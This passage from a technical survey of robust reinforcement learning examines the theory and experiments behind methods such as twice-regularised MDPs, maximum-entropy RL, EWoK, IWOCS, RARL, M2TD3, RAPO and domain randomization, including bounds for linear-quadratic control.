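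$$\min_{\|u\|\le\alpha}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(r_0(s,a)+u(a)\right)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r_0(s,a)-\alpha\|\pi_s\|.$$

The worst case is the ordinary expected reward minus a penalty on the policy (a regulariser). In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor proved that this equivalence holds for the whole value function and extends to other reward sets that are independent across states. The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), notes that similar results are well established in supervised learning.

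The length $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt A$ for an even mix of $A$ actions, so the penalty favours randomising. If two actions both have a reward of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the worst-case reward is 0.5 for always choosing the same action and about 0.65 for choosing each with equal probability. Estimating the gradient of this objective requires only data from the nominal environment.

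### What uncertain transitions add

If the transition probabilities in state $s$ can also change by an array of length at most $\beta$, the penalty becomes

$$\|\pi_s\|\left(\alpha+\gamma\beta\|V\|\right),$$

where $\|V\|$ is the Euclidean length of the list of all state values. The regulariser now depends on the values as well as the policy, hence "twice regularized".

This ball includes changes that leave the probabilities not adding up to one. In the two-outcome example, $\|V\|=10$, so a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary lower the mean from 9 to 8 by cutting the good outcome's probability to 0.8 without raising the bad one's. The penalty therefore depends on where the designer sets zero on the value scale. Adding 100 to both values doesn't change the decision but raises the penalty from 1 to about 14.9. The later formula of Kumar and colleagues avoids this by subtracting the average value.

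The convergence proof also limits the radius $\beta$. It requires $\beta$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$, which is 0.00032 in the running example with 1,000 states. It also effectively requires $\beta$ to be no larger than the smallest probability of any next state, so the permitted radius is zero if even one transition is impossible, as in most grid worlds and all deterministic simulators.

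The regulariser saves a lot of computation time in tabular planning. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the regulariser, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved a minimisation at each update. Both methods gave the same values. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. The 2021 paper left function approximation to future work, but *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* adds learning algorithms and experiments with function approximation on continuous physical tasks. A neural-network learner has to approximate $\|V\|$ because it cannot list the values of all states.

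### Maximum-entropy learning

The entropy bonus in SAC and other maximum-entropy methods is a regulariser, and engineers had noticed that the resulting policies tolerate disturbances well. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove why in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a worst case over rewards in which action $a$ has reward $r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. With finitely many actions, this is never less than the nominal reward, so the uncertainty set is an odd model of danger. Subtracting the constant $\log A$ at each step, where $A$ is the number of actions, gives a more sensible set. With two actions chosen 90% and 10% of the time, the adversary then subtracts 0.59 from the common action's reward and adds 1.61 to the rare one's. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers,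 showed that any robust-reward problem has a matching maximum-entropy problem. However, the matching reward is $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy itself, so constructing the matching problem requires solving the robust problem first.

The result for transitions matters more here. Consider an episode of $T$ steps with positive rewards, a nominal kernel $p$ and an altered kernel $\tilde p$. Applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm of the return leads to

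$$\mathbb E_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ge T\exp\Big(\mathbb E_{p}\Big[\sum_t\tfrac1T\log r_t+\mathcal H(s_{t+1})+\mathcal H(\pi)\Big]-\varepsilon\Big)$$

for every $\tilde p$ in the set

$$\mathbb E_{p}\Big[\sum_t\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's action and $\mathcal H(s_{t+1})$ is the entropy of the next state. Maximum-entropy learning can maximise the right-hand side by training on a pessimistic reward that combines the logarithm of the real reward with the next-state entropy.

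Eysenbach and Levine state the bound without the $-\varepsilon$, but that version cannot hold in general. In a one-step problem with a constant reward of 1, two equally likely actions, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in the next state, reward plus policy entropy is 1.69 under any dynamics. The formula without $-\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound of 8.3, so it can hold here only if the uncertainty set is empty.

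The corrected bound is valid but very weak over long episodes. With ten actions and next states in an interval of length 20, the integral for the unchanged environment is 200, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 200\approx5.3$ per step for the set to contain that environment. The two entropies offset at most 3.7 of this if the noise is as before, so the guarantee shrinks by a factor of nearly five with each step. After 1,000 steps it is about $10^{-685}$ of the nominal return, even when every reward is the same.

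An engineer would also not choose this set, because it depends on the policy and limits only the average change over a trajectory. The adversary can therefore make large changes in a few states if it makes small ones elsewhere. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the set differs from the usual KL sets, against which maximum-entropy learning may not be robust. The theorem also excludes continuous deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, where the next state's entropy is minus infinity. In practice, people normally run SAC on the real reward rather than the pessimistic one.

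Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole for each trained policy. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time under small displacements. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, whereas the standard policy always took the same one. When they pushed a puck off course mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with large pushes, so an engineer cannot rely on SAC's default setting.

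### Resampling the next state

Another option is to leave the reward and the algorithm alone and alter the data. For a KL ball, the worst kernel is an exponential reweighting of the nominal one. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, imitate it with a method called EWoK, for "estimates the worst kernel". At each training step:

1. The current policy chooses an action.
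2. The simulator draws $N$ next states from the same state and action.
3. EWoK keeps one of them, with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\kappa}$.
4. Any standard algorithm trains on the result as if it were an ordinary transition.

In the two-outcome example, $\kappa\approx12.3$ should raise the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.2. EWoK raises it to about 0.18 with ten draws and to 0.13 with two. The number of draws also limits the adversary, because ten draws include the bad state only 65% of the time, even if $\kappa$ is close to zero.

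The convergence theorem covers a fixed policy. Each round computes the exact value of that policy under the current kernel $P_n$ and reweights the nominal kernel accordingly. If $V_{\text{rob}}$ is the policy's true worst-case value, then

$$\|V_{P_n}-V_{\text{rob}}\|_\infty\le\gamma^n\|V_{P^0}-V_{\text{rob}}\|_\infty.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the error halves every 69 rounds. The practical algorithm changes the policy, the fitted values and the kernel simultaneously. It also uses a single $\kappa$ everywhere, whereas a fixed KL radius would require a different $\kappa$ for each state–action pair.

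EWoK needs a simulator that can return to the same state and sample the next state from it repeatedly. If the simulator is deterministic, all $N$ samples are identical and the method has no effect, so Wang and colleagues add noise. In Cartpole they add it to the cart's position. For a two-legged walker they add it to the action, because noise in the state could produce a physically impossible posture. EWoK's adversary can therefore only choose among unlucky draws of this noise. It cannot, for example, lengthen the walker's legs.

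Even so, policies trained with EWoK generally lost less reward than those trained with the base algorithm alone when the walker's physical parameters changed. Wang and colleagues tested standing, walking and running tasks with SAC and TD3, using ten draws and $\kappa=0.2$, which makes a next state worth 1 less than another about 150 times as likely to be kept. After training in the nominal environment, they varied thigh length from its original 0.225 to values between 0.1 and 0.5, varied torso length as well, and raised joint damping up to a hundredfold. In the running task, EWoK scored lower than the base algorithm under nominal conditions. In Cartpole, it also beat domain randomization, which had been trained separately on each parameter that the test varied. The paper reports results as curves over 5 to 40 random seeds, with no summary score, so the gains are hard to compare with those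 of other methods.

The ordinary algorithm trains in the same noisy environment, so the comparison isolates the effect of resampling. The DR-SAC experiments lacked such a control. The KL theory does not explain why resampled noise should protect against a longer thigh.

### Adding one bad environment at a time

An engineer who can set the simulator's parameters can search for bad environments directly. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, start from a known property of sa-rectangular sets:

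$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^\pi_P(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\max_\pi V^\pi_P(s).$$

The right-hand side contains only ordinary problems, one for each fixed kernel. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), solves one kernel $P_0$, then looks for the kernel $P_1$ that is worst for the resulting policy, solves that too, and repeats. After step $i$ it scores each action by its lowest optimal value so far,

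$$Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q^*_{P_j}(s,a),$$

and chooses the action with the highest score. It stops when the policy's measured worst case agrees with $Q_i$ at the starting state.

Zouitine and colleagues prove that $Q_i$ never rises as the list of kernels grows and never falls below the true robust value. It therefore converges, but its limit may be above the true robust value, because each $Q^*_{P_j}$ is calculated as if the agent knew its environment was $P_j$ and would act optimally for it from then on.

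This can go wrong. Suppose the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.7 or enter a room with two buttons, only one of which gives a reward of 1. In one kernel it is the left button, and in the other it is the right. Entering has $Q_i = 1$ under both kernels, so the agent enters. Each button then has a minimum value of 0, because it gives no reward under one of the kernels. Both kernels are already on the list, so the search finds no new kernel to add. A rectangular set would also contain a kernel where neither button gives a reward, and adding that kernel would correct the mistake, but a set defined by a few physical parameters may not contain one.

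On a 36-state grid with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst wind after two iterations and matched robust value iteration. The deep version trains a SAC policy for each environment on its list and, in every state, uses the policy with the lowest value estimate. Those estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the network that estimates the values is also trained to predict the next state, and IWOCS ignores a value estimate where this prediction is poor. If no estimate is usable, it uses a default policy trained with domain randomization.

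### IWOCS on MuJoCo

The table gives worst-case scores over a grid of physical parameters, averaged over ten seeds. As in the time-constrained experiments, TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. One version of IWOCS searches for bad environments on a grid, and the other uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method.

| Task and number of uncertain parameters | Domain randomization | IWOCS, grid | IWOCS, CMA-ES |
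|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Ant, 3 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hopper, 2 | 0.87 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| Hopper, 3 | 0.73 | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Humanoid standing up, 2 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid standing up, 3 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Inverted pendulum, 2 | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Walker, 2 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
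| Walker, 3 | 0.65 | 2.33 | 2.10 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 2.04 | 1.88 |

IWOCS looks about twice as good as M2TD3 on the averages, but much of that advantage comes from Hopper. Without the two Hopper rows, the averages drop to 1.22 and 1.08.

The incremental search contributed little to the higher Hopper score. With two uncertain parameters, the default policy already had the same worst-case score as the final one, and all ten runs stopped after one iteration. The choice of base algorithm may explain some of the gain, since plain SAC, trained only in the nominal environment, scores about 2.7 on this scale. On other tasks, SAC's entropy bonus was not enough to make it robust. Plain SAC's worst-case score on the two-parameter Walker was 0.8 before rescaling, against 3.14 for M2TD3. The search did nearly double the default policy's worst-case score on the two-parameter HalfCheetah, and it added about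 9% on Walker.

IWOCS did badly on Ant, where the CMA-ES version scored below non-robust TD3 with two uncertain parameters. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that near-zero mass and friction make the robot's movement chaotic and fill SAC's training data with misleading transitions. But according to their list of parameters, only masses vary in Ant, so friction cannot be part of the reason. IWOCS depends on solving each individual problem reasonably well. Plain SAC also did worse than TD3 on Ant, which fits the broader explanation that these problems are hard to solve.

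Zouitine and colleagues gave every method the same four or five million training steps, but did not count the steps used to search for bad environments. CMA-ES tries up to 600 candidates for each of ten settings of the prediction threshold. With one episode of up to 1,000 steps per candidate, an iteration can use another six million steps, more than the training budget. Running times rose from 18–25 hours for SAC to 36–48 hours.

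### Regularised policy iteration on recorded data

Without a simulator, the learner has to build an uncertainty set from data. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) train several neural-network models of the dynamics on one dataset and treat them as the set. The models agree where data are plentiful and tend to diverge elsewhere, which makes the worst case more pessimistic there.

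Their method, RRPI, adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one, $\pi_i$. The robust update is then

$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\left[\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_i}e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\right].$$

Repeating it converges to a function $Q_i$, and the next policy is $\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_i(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\alpha}$. The policy shifts gradually toward actions with higher values. If $\alpha=1$ and one action's value stays 0.1 above another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows about 150-fold over 50 rounds.

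Lin and colleagues also prove that the unpenalised worst-case return never falls from one round to the next. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the best penalised worst-case return is at least the old policy's worst-case return. Removing the penalty cannot lower the new policy's return. With exact updates, the sequence of policies converges to an optimal robust policy for the given set.

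The implementation replaces the exact updates with neural networks and sampled averages. Each update uses whichever model gives the lowest target, so the worst-case model can change from one step to the next. The real dynamics are not guaranteed to be among the learned models.

The tests use 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. RRPI averaged 89.1 over four seeds, and PMDB, the best of the earlier methods compared, averaged 88.2. RRPI did better on 11 datasets, but without two of the Walker datasets, PMDB would have the higher average. On HalfCheetah, RRPI was about four points behind on average.

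The ablation is stronger evidence for the worst-case step. When Lin and colleagues used a randomly chosen model instead of the worst one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10% and in one case by 72%, and results varied more between seeds. But they ran every test in the simulator that had produced the data. The experiments therefore show that the method copes with errors in its own models, but they don't test it under changed conditions such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

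### Losses and costs compared

| Method | What the theorem covers | What changes in practice | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice regularisation | Exact tabular values, very small radius | Fitted values, approximate $\|V\|$ | 2.5 times ordinary policy evaluation on a small grid |
| Maximum-entropy learning | Pessimistic reward, noisy dynamics | Ordinary reward, often a deterministic simulator | None beyond SAC |
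| EWoK | Fixed policy, exact values, KL set | Few draws, one $\kappa$, everything learned at once | 10–15 draws per step, about one extra hour on five or six |
| IWOCS | An upper bound that converges | Non-rectangular set, fitted values, fallback policy | About twice SAC's running time |
| RRPI | Exact updates over a given set | Learned models stand in for the set | Several models to train and compare at each update |

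EWoK is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing training run, but it adds little training time only if the simulator is fast. If simulation takes most of the time, ten draws per step could make training nearly ten times slower. EWoK also doesn't let an engineer specify that a robot may be up to 20% heavier. IWOCS accepts such a range directly, but it takes more computation and has a weaker theoretical guarantee.

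None of these papers gives a sample-complexity bound for its neural-network version. In 2021, Derman and colleagues listed sample-complexity analysis as future work even for their tabular method.

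## Training on many simulated environments

IWOCS adds one bad simulator at a time, but most engineers train a single policy on many simulators at once. They either train an adversary to find difficult conditions or draw the simulators at random. These methods came before the theory about them, most of which concerns random sampling rather than adversaries.

### Learned forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot's policy against a second neural network that pushes the robot. The paper argues that an engineer cannot list every way the real robot may differ from the simulated one, but that many differences act like extra forces. For example, high friction resembles a force at the contact points opposing motion.

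Their algorithm, RARL, solves a game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(s_t),\quad b_t\sim\nu(s_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the force that the adversary $\nu$ applies. In Hopper it acts on the foot, and in HalfCheetah it acts on the torso and both feet. Training alternates between improving the policy for several iterations against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against the fixed policy. The largest permitted force corresponds to the radius. If it is too large, the robot cannot do the task and training becomes unstable.

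The uncertainty set contains only changes that the adversary's forces can produce. An extra kilogram in Hopper's torso adds a downward force of about 10 newtons there, which a push on the foot does not reproduce. Any robustness to a heavier torso is therefore an empirical finding and does not follow from the objective. Pinto and colleagues found that their policies coped better with changed mass and friction. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. On four of the five tasks, the average reward was higher than with the same base algorithm without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

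Games of this kind have an equilibrium, but the exact methods that Pinto and colleagues considered take time exponential in the number of actions. Alternating updates are much cheaper and can fail even in an easy game. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method…*, give the example

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy,$$

where one player chooses $x$ to maximise $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is at zero. If each player in turn moves to its best response, $x$ becomes $\alpha y/2$ and then $y$ becomes $-\alpha x/2$. With $\alpha=3$, every round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 2.25.

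Small simultaneous gradient steps do converge here. With a step size of 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 15% per step. But in the earlier game $xy$, such steps spiral outwards, so neither schedule converges in every game. RARL stops each phase before it reaches a best response, which makes the divergence less likely. Each network still has to learn in an environment that changes as the other trains.

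### Adversarial actions

An adversary can also act through the robot's own motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this problem. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$, which resembles a sudden push. In the noisy version, the robot carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight.

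The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular set. It resembles R-contamination, except that the adversary can pick only next states that one of the robot's actions would produce, so the adversary cannot move an upright robot straight to the floor. Unlike a KL ball, the set remains useful in a deterministic simulator.

Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal for the probabilistic version and that a form of policy iteration finds it. Each round solves an ordinary MDP to find the best policy against the current adversary, then makes a one-step improvement to the adversary. With finitely many states, the error in the value is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ per round. If the adversary moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its improved policy, this factor becomes $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, the factor is 0.999, so halving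 the error could take about 690 rounds instead of 69.

The noisy version is harder. The best policy may have to randomise, and each improvement step is itself a max–min problem.

The convergence proof requires an exact solution of the policy's MDP in every round, which a neural network does not provide. Tessler and colleagues leave the analysis of approximate solutions to future work, which they expect to be difficult because a small change in the adversary can completely change the policy's best response. Their deep versions use the same game structure but lack the convergence guarantee. In MuJoCo tests, these versions produced robust policies and often improved performance even without any disturbance, which suggests that the adversary also acts as a regulariser.

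### Simulator parameters in the critic

M2TD3, the algorithm of Tanabe and colleagues, starts from a range of physical parameters $\omega$, such as mass and friction, that stay fixed during an episode. It extends TD3, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. The critic in M2TD3 takes the simulator's parameters as an extra input, so that $Q(s,a,\omega)$ estimates the value of an action in the simulator with parameters $\omega$. Training proceeds as follows:

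1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws $\omega$ and runs the policy in that simulator.
2. It stores every transition together with $\omega$ and fits the critic to a random batch of stored transitions.
3. It changes the policy to raise the average of $Q(s,\pi(s),\hat\omega)$ over stored states, and at the same time changes the estimated worst parameters $\hat\omega$ to lower it.

The critic's extra input lets the algorithm calculate, without another simulation, how a slightly heavier robot would perform. It also lets the critic learn from every simulator's data. RARL's critic lacks this input, so it has to relearn its values whenever the adversary changes.

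Gradient descent on $\hat\omega$ can get stuck at parameters that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst in the range. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep five candidates for $\hat\omega$, train against the worst of them, and replace any that lie too close to another or are rarely the worst. On an inverted pendulum with uncertain mass, the worst-case score averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of about 90 to 130. When they did not replace candidates that were rarely the worst, the average was 541.

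M2TD3 has no convergence proof, and its objective would differ from the true worst case even with a perfect critic. The stored states come from all the simulators sampled so far, whereas the true objective depends on the states the policy visits in the worst one. If the worst case is a heavy robot that spends much of its time stumbling, for example, those states may be a small part of the batch. Sampling only near $\hat\omega$ would reduce this mismatch, but the critic would then learn little about the rest of the range and might miss a worse case there. The algorithm therefore samples uniformly at first and gradually concentrates around the candidates.

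### RAPO

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, from April 2026, Kim and Sreenath try to limit a learned adversary with the KL dual. Their method, RAPO, builds on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and on a collection of deterministic simulators with different physical parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy collects trajectories in the nominal simulator.
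2. For each recorded state and action, RAPO draws several next states from the collection of simulators.
3. A network called AdvNet predicts $\eta=1/\lambda$, the inverse of the KL multiplier, and a bisection search adjusts the prediction to the KL radius.
4. The KL dual with this $\eta$ gives the value targets, and PPO updates the policy and critic.
5. RAPO raises the sampling weight of simulators that lead to low-value next states, within a second KL limit.

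The collection deals with the problem of deterministic transitions. Each simulator gives one next state, but a mixture gives several, which a KL adversary can reweight. Kim and Sreenath write that the guarantee extends beyond the sampled environments, but a KL ball around a mixture of these simulators adds no next states beyond those the simulators produce. The adversary can also give more weight to a heavy robot at one step and a light one at the next.

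An error of $\delta$ in $\eta$ changes the value target by only about $\delta^2$, because the dual is flat at its maximum, and the robust Bellman update still shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$. Both results are proved for the update itself and do not show that training the networks converges.

Another problem is that the published loss for AdvNet rewards the network for lowering the value target and penalises it only for exceeding the KL radius, although the dual requires a maximum over $\eta$. In the two-outcome example, the correct value is $\eta\approx0.081$, which gives the true worst-case mean of 8. At $\eta=0.01$, there is no penalty and the formula gives about 4.6, far below any mean the adversary could achieve. The bisection prevents this if it always returns the $\eta$ that uses up the radius exactly, but the loss has zero slope at that point, so AdvNet would receive no training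 signal.

Kim and Sreenath replaced AdvNet with a root search that stopped after a limited number of iterations, and robustness fell. This does not show what the network contributes. Both versions are meant to compute the same number, and 20 bisection steps narrow the search range by a factor of about a million, so stopping the search early is a surprising explanation for a large difference.

Another bound in the paper compares the states visited under RAPO's approximate adversary with those visited under the true worst kernel. Some of its terms shrink with more simulators and samples, but two grow with the square roots of the KL limits, so the bound is weakest when the designer asks for the most robustness.

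Kim and Sreenath first tested RAPO on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values; the training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Over five seeds, RAPO roughly matched PPO inside the training range and lost less reward outside it than PPO, domain randomization, RARL or EPOpt (which trains on the worst fraction of sampled simulators). The second task was a simulated quadrotor that must carry a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both, along with the random forces.

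| Method | Path error, harder test (cm) | Path error, training conditions (cm) | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 9.4 | 7.6 | 0% |
| EPOpt | 13.9 | 9.1 | 16% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 14.6 | 7.8 | 12% |
| RARL | 15.2 | 8.4 | 25% |
| PPO | 18.2 | 7.5 | 40% |

In the harder test, RAPO's path error is about a third lower than the next best method's, and it loses almost no accuracy under training conditions. The crash rates are less reliable. The paper reports rates of 12% and 16% from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only produce multiples of 5%. Zero crashes in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%, so the test does not show that RAPO avoids crashes better than domain randomization.

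### Domain randomization

Domain randomization has no adversary. The designer chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ over the simulator's parameters, draws new ones for each episode, and trains an ordinary algorithm to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^\pi_{P_\omega}\right].$$

Domain randomization maximizes average return, which a policy can raise by doing better in common conditions at the expense of rare ones. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine out of ten equally likely floors and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 80 on all of them. Domain randomization favors the first, with an average of 90, although its worst case is 0. If the difficult floor made up more than 20% of the draws, the second policy would have the higher average. The distribution therefore determines how much protection the policy gives, much as the radius of the uncertainty set does in a robust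 MDP.

Average performance is also easier to optimise than worst-case performance. Tanabe and colleagues found a few tasks on which domain randomization beat M2TD3 even in the worst case, and they suggest that this is because worst-case training is unstable.

The best-known success came in 2019, when OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube. The training widened the parameter ranges automatically as the policy improved. In an earlier project, randomizing the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot to walk outside the simulator, and the engineers also had to build a better model of its motors.

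*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works up to November 2026 and describes how engineers combine three techniques. They randomize some simulator parameters, correct the simulator with real measurements, and train policies that use recent observations to infer the remaining differences between simulation and reality. One such policy adapts to new terrain within a fraction of a second. Fast simulators have made this training quick. In 2022, one group took about 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground, using thousands of simulated copies at once.

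The ranges are still set mostly by trial and judgement. Some recent systems use a language model to generate them, and in one case the result matched a human-designed set-up. He and Xu call for matched experiments to separate the contributions of randomization, simulator correction and adaptation. They also graded one claim from each of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer in robotics. Only 8% both isolated the effect of the transferred component and reported how much results varied, and they found no independent replication that met their definition. The successes on hardware are real, but they provide little evidence of how much of the benefit comes from randomization.

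### A bound for uniform randomization

An average over simulators implies a weak guarantee for each of them. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, and let a policy's shortfall in a simulator be how far its return falls below the best possible return there. Shortfalls cannot be negative, so if the average is $\Delta$, no single shortfall can exceed $M\Delta$. A policy with memory can achieve a small average shortfall by using its early transitions to work out which simulator it is in.

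Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues used this kind of model in 2022 to prove the first bounds for uniform randomization. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten one of them. If any two simulators differ clearly in some transition, the shortfall in the real system over an episode of $H$ steps is at most of order

$$M^3\log(MH).$$

If the simulators can be almost identical, the order is $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$. Both results assume that the real system is one of the $M$ simulators and that training finds the best policy with memory.

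The first bound grows only with the logarithm of $H$, so the loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. For ordinary robot tasks, however, the factor $M^3$ makes the bound too large to be useful. With 1,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss cannot exceed 1,000, but the formula without its constants exceeds that with only five simulators. A grid of ten values for each of three physical parameters has 1,000 simulators, for which the formula gives about $10^{10}$. The theorem supports randomizing widely and then identifying the system, but it does not explain why this works when the range of simulators is large.

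### Randomization in linear-quadratic control

Sharper results exist for the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control input plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in both:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t.$$

The best controller is linear, $u_t=Kx_t$. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design $K$ when the engineer does not know $A$ and $B$ and estimates them from $N$ experiments with random inputs. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimises the largest excess cost, relative to the best controller for each system, over all systems in a confidence region around the estimate. Domain randomization minimises the average cost over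 systems drawn uniformly from the same region.

With $N$ experiments, estimation errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. The cost is flat around the best controller, so a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error, which shrinks as $1/N$. Earlier analysis established this rate for certainty equivalence but only $1/\sqrt N$ for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control also achieves $1/N$. With 100 times as many experiments, the bound on its excess cost falls by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

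The methods still differ in what multiplies $1/N$. Let $G$ be a matrix that combines how costly an error in each parameter is with how poorly the experiments reveal that parameter, and let $d$ be the number of unknown parameters. For large $N$, the bounds on excess cost are, up to constants,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G)}{N}\ \text{ for domain randomization},\qquad \frac{d\,\|G\|}{N}\ \text{ for robust control}.$$

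The trace adds up the contributions of all directions in which the estimate can be wrong, while $d\|G\|$ counts every direction as if it were the worst. A system with three states and three inputs has 18 unknown entries, so the second bound can be up to 18 times the first. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on $\operatorname{tr}(G)/N$ in the long run, apart from constants, so domain randomization attains the optimal rate. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the gap for robust control is fundamental because a worst-case design concentrates on the most harmful direction. They have not proved this with a lower bound. In their simulations of a three-state system with 500 random seeds, domain randomization converged faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence.

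With little data the order can reverse, and robust control can do better than certainty-equivalent control. Consider a system with one state, $x_{t+1}=1.05x_t+u_t+w_t$, where control is heavily penalised ($R=1000$) and the engineer estimates the coefficient 1.05 as 1.01. The certainty-equivalent controller is too weak, so the state is multiplied by about 1.008 at each step and grows without limit. Robust control over an interval of coefficients that contains 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8 stabilises the system.

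The theorems apply only above a minimum number of experiments. In this example, that threshold contains a factor of about $10^8$ for robust control and $4\times10^{22}$ for domain randomization. Fujinami and colleagues stress that these thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. In their experiments, domain randomization needed fewer trials than certainty equivalence to stabilise a system, but nobody has proved this advantage.

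The result also depends on a sampling region that shrinks as data accumulate. A distribution of fixed width adds a term to the bound that more data cannot reduce. Keeping the same range of masses throughout a project is therefore a different method from the one in the theorem.

### Finding the randomized controller

Those bounds assume that the best averaged controller has already been found. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) studies how to find it with gradient descent that draws new systems at every step, as engineers usually do. It proves that the method gets within any chosen error of the best controller if it starts from a suitable one and draws enough systems per step.

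The proof uses gradient dominance, which it can guarantee only if the systems are almost identical. The permitted spread is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the optimal cost, with a further factor of 50,000. For the one-state system above, the coefficient could vary by only about $10^{-17}$, less than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Nguyen-Le and Matni call the condition very restrictive.

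The method worked far outside it. On a linearised model of a cart balancing a pole, with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, drawing new systems gave lower and more consistent costs over 1,000 trials than using a fixed set of eight. Drawing new systems took 40.5 seconds on average, compared with 33.1 for the fixed set.

Legged robots differ greatly from this setting. A linear model can describe small movements around a standing posture, but not a fall or the abrupt change in forces when a foot strikes the ground. The policy is a neural network instead of a single matrix. The data collection is also hard to carry over, because a walking robot that receives random motor commands will soon fall. Fujinami and colleagues did find the same pattern on a nonlinear pendulum, where randomization beat certainty equivalence with little data and matched its rate with more, but they had no theorem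 for this case.

### Randomization fitted to recorded data

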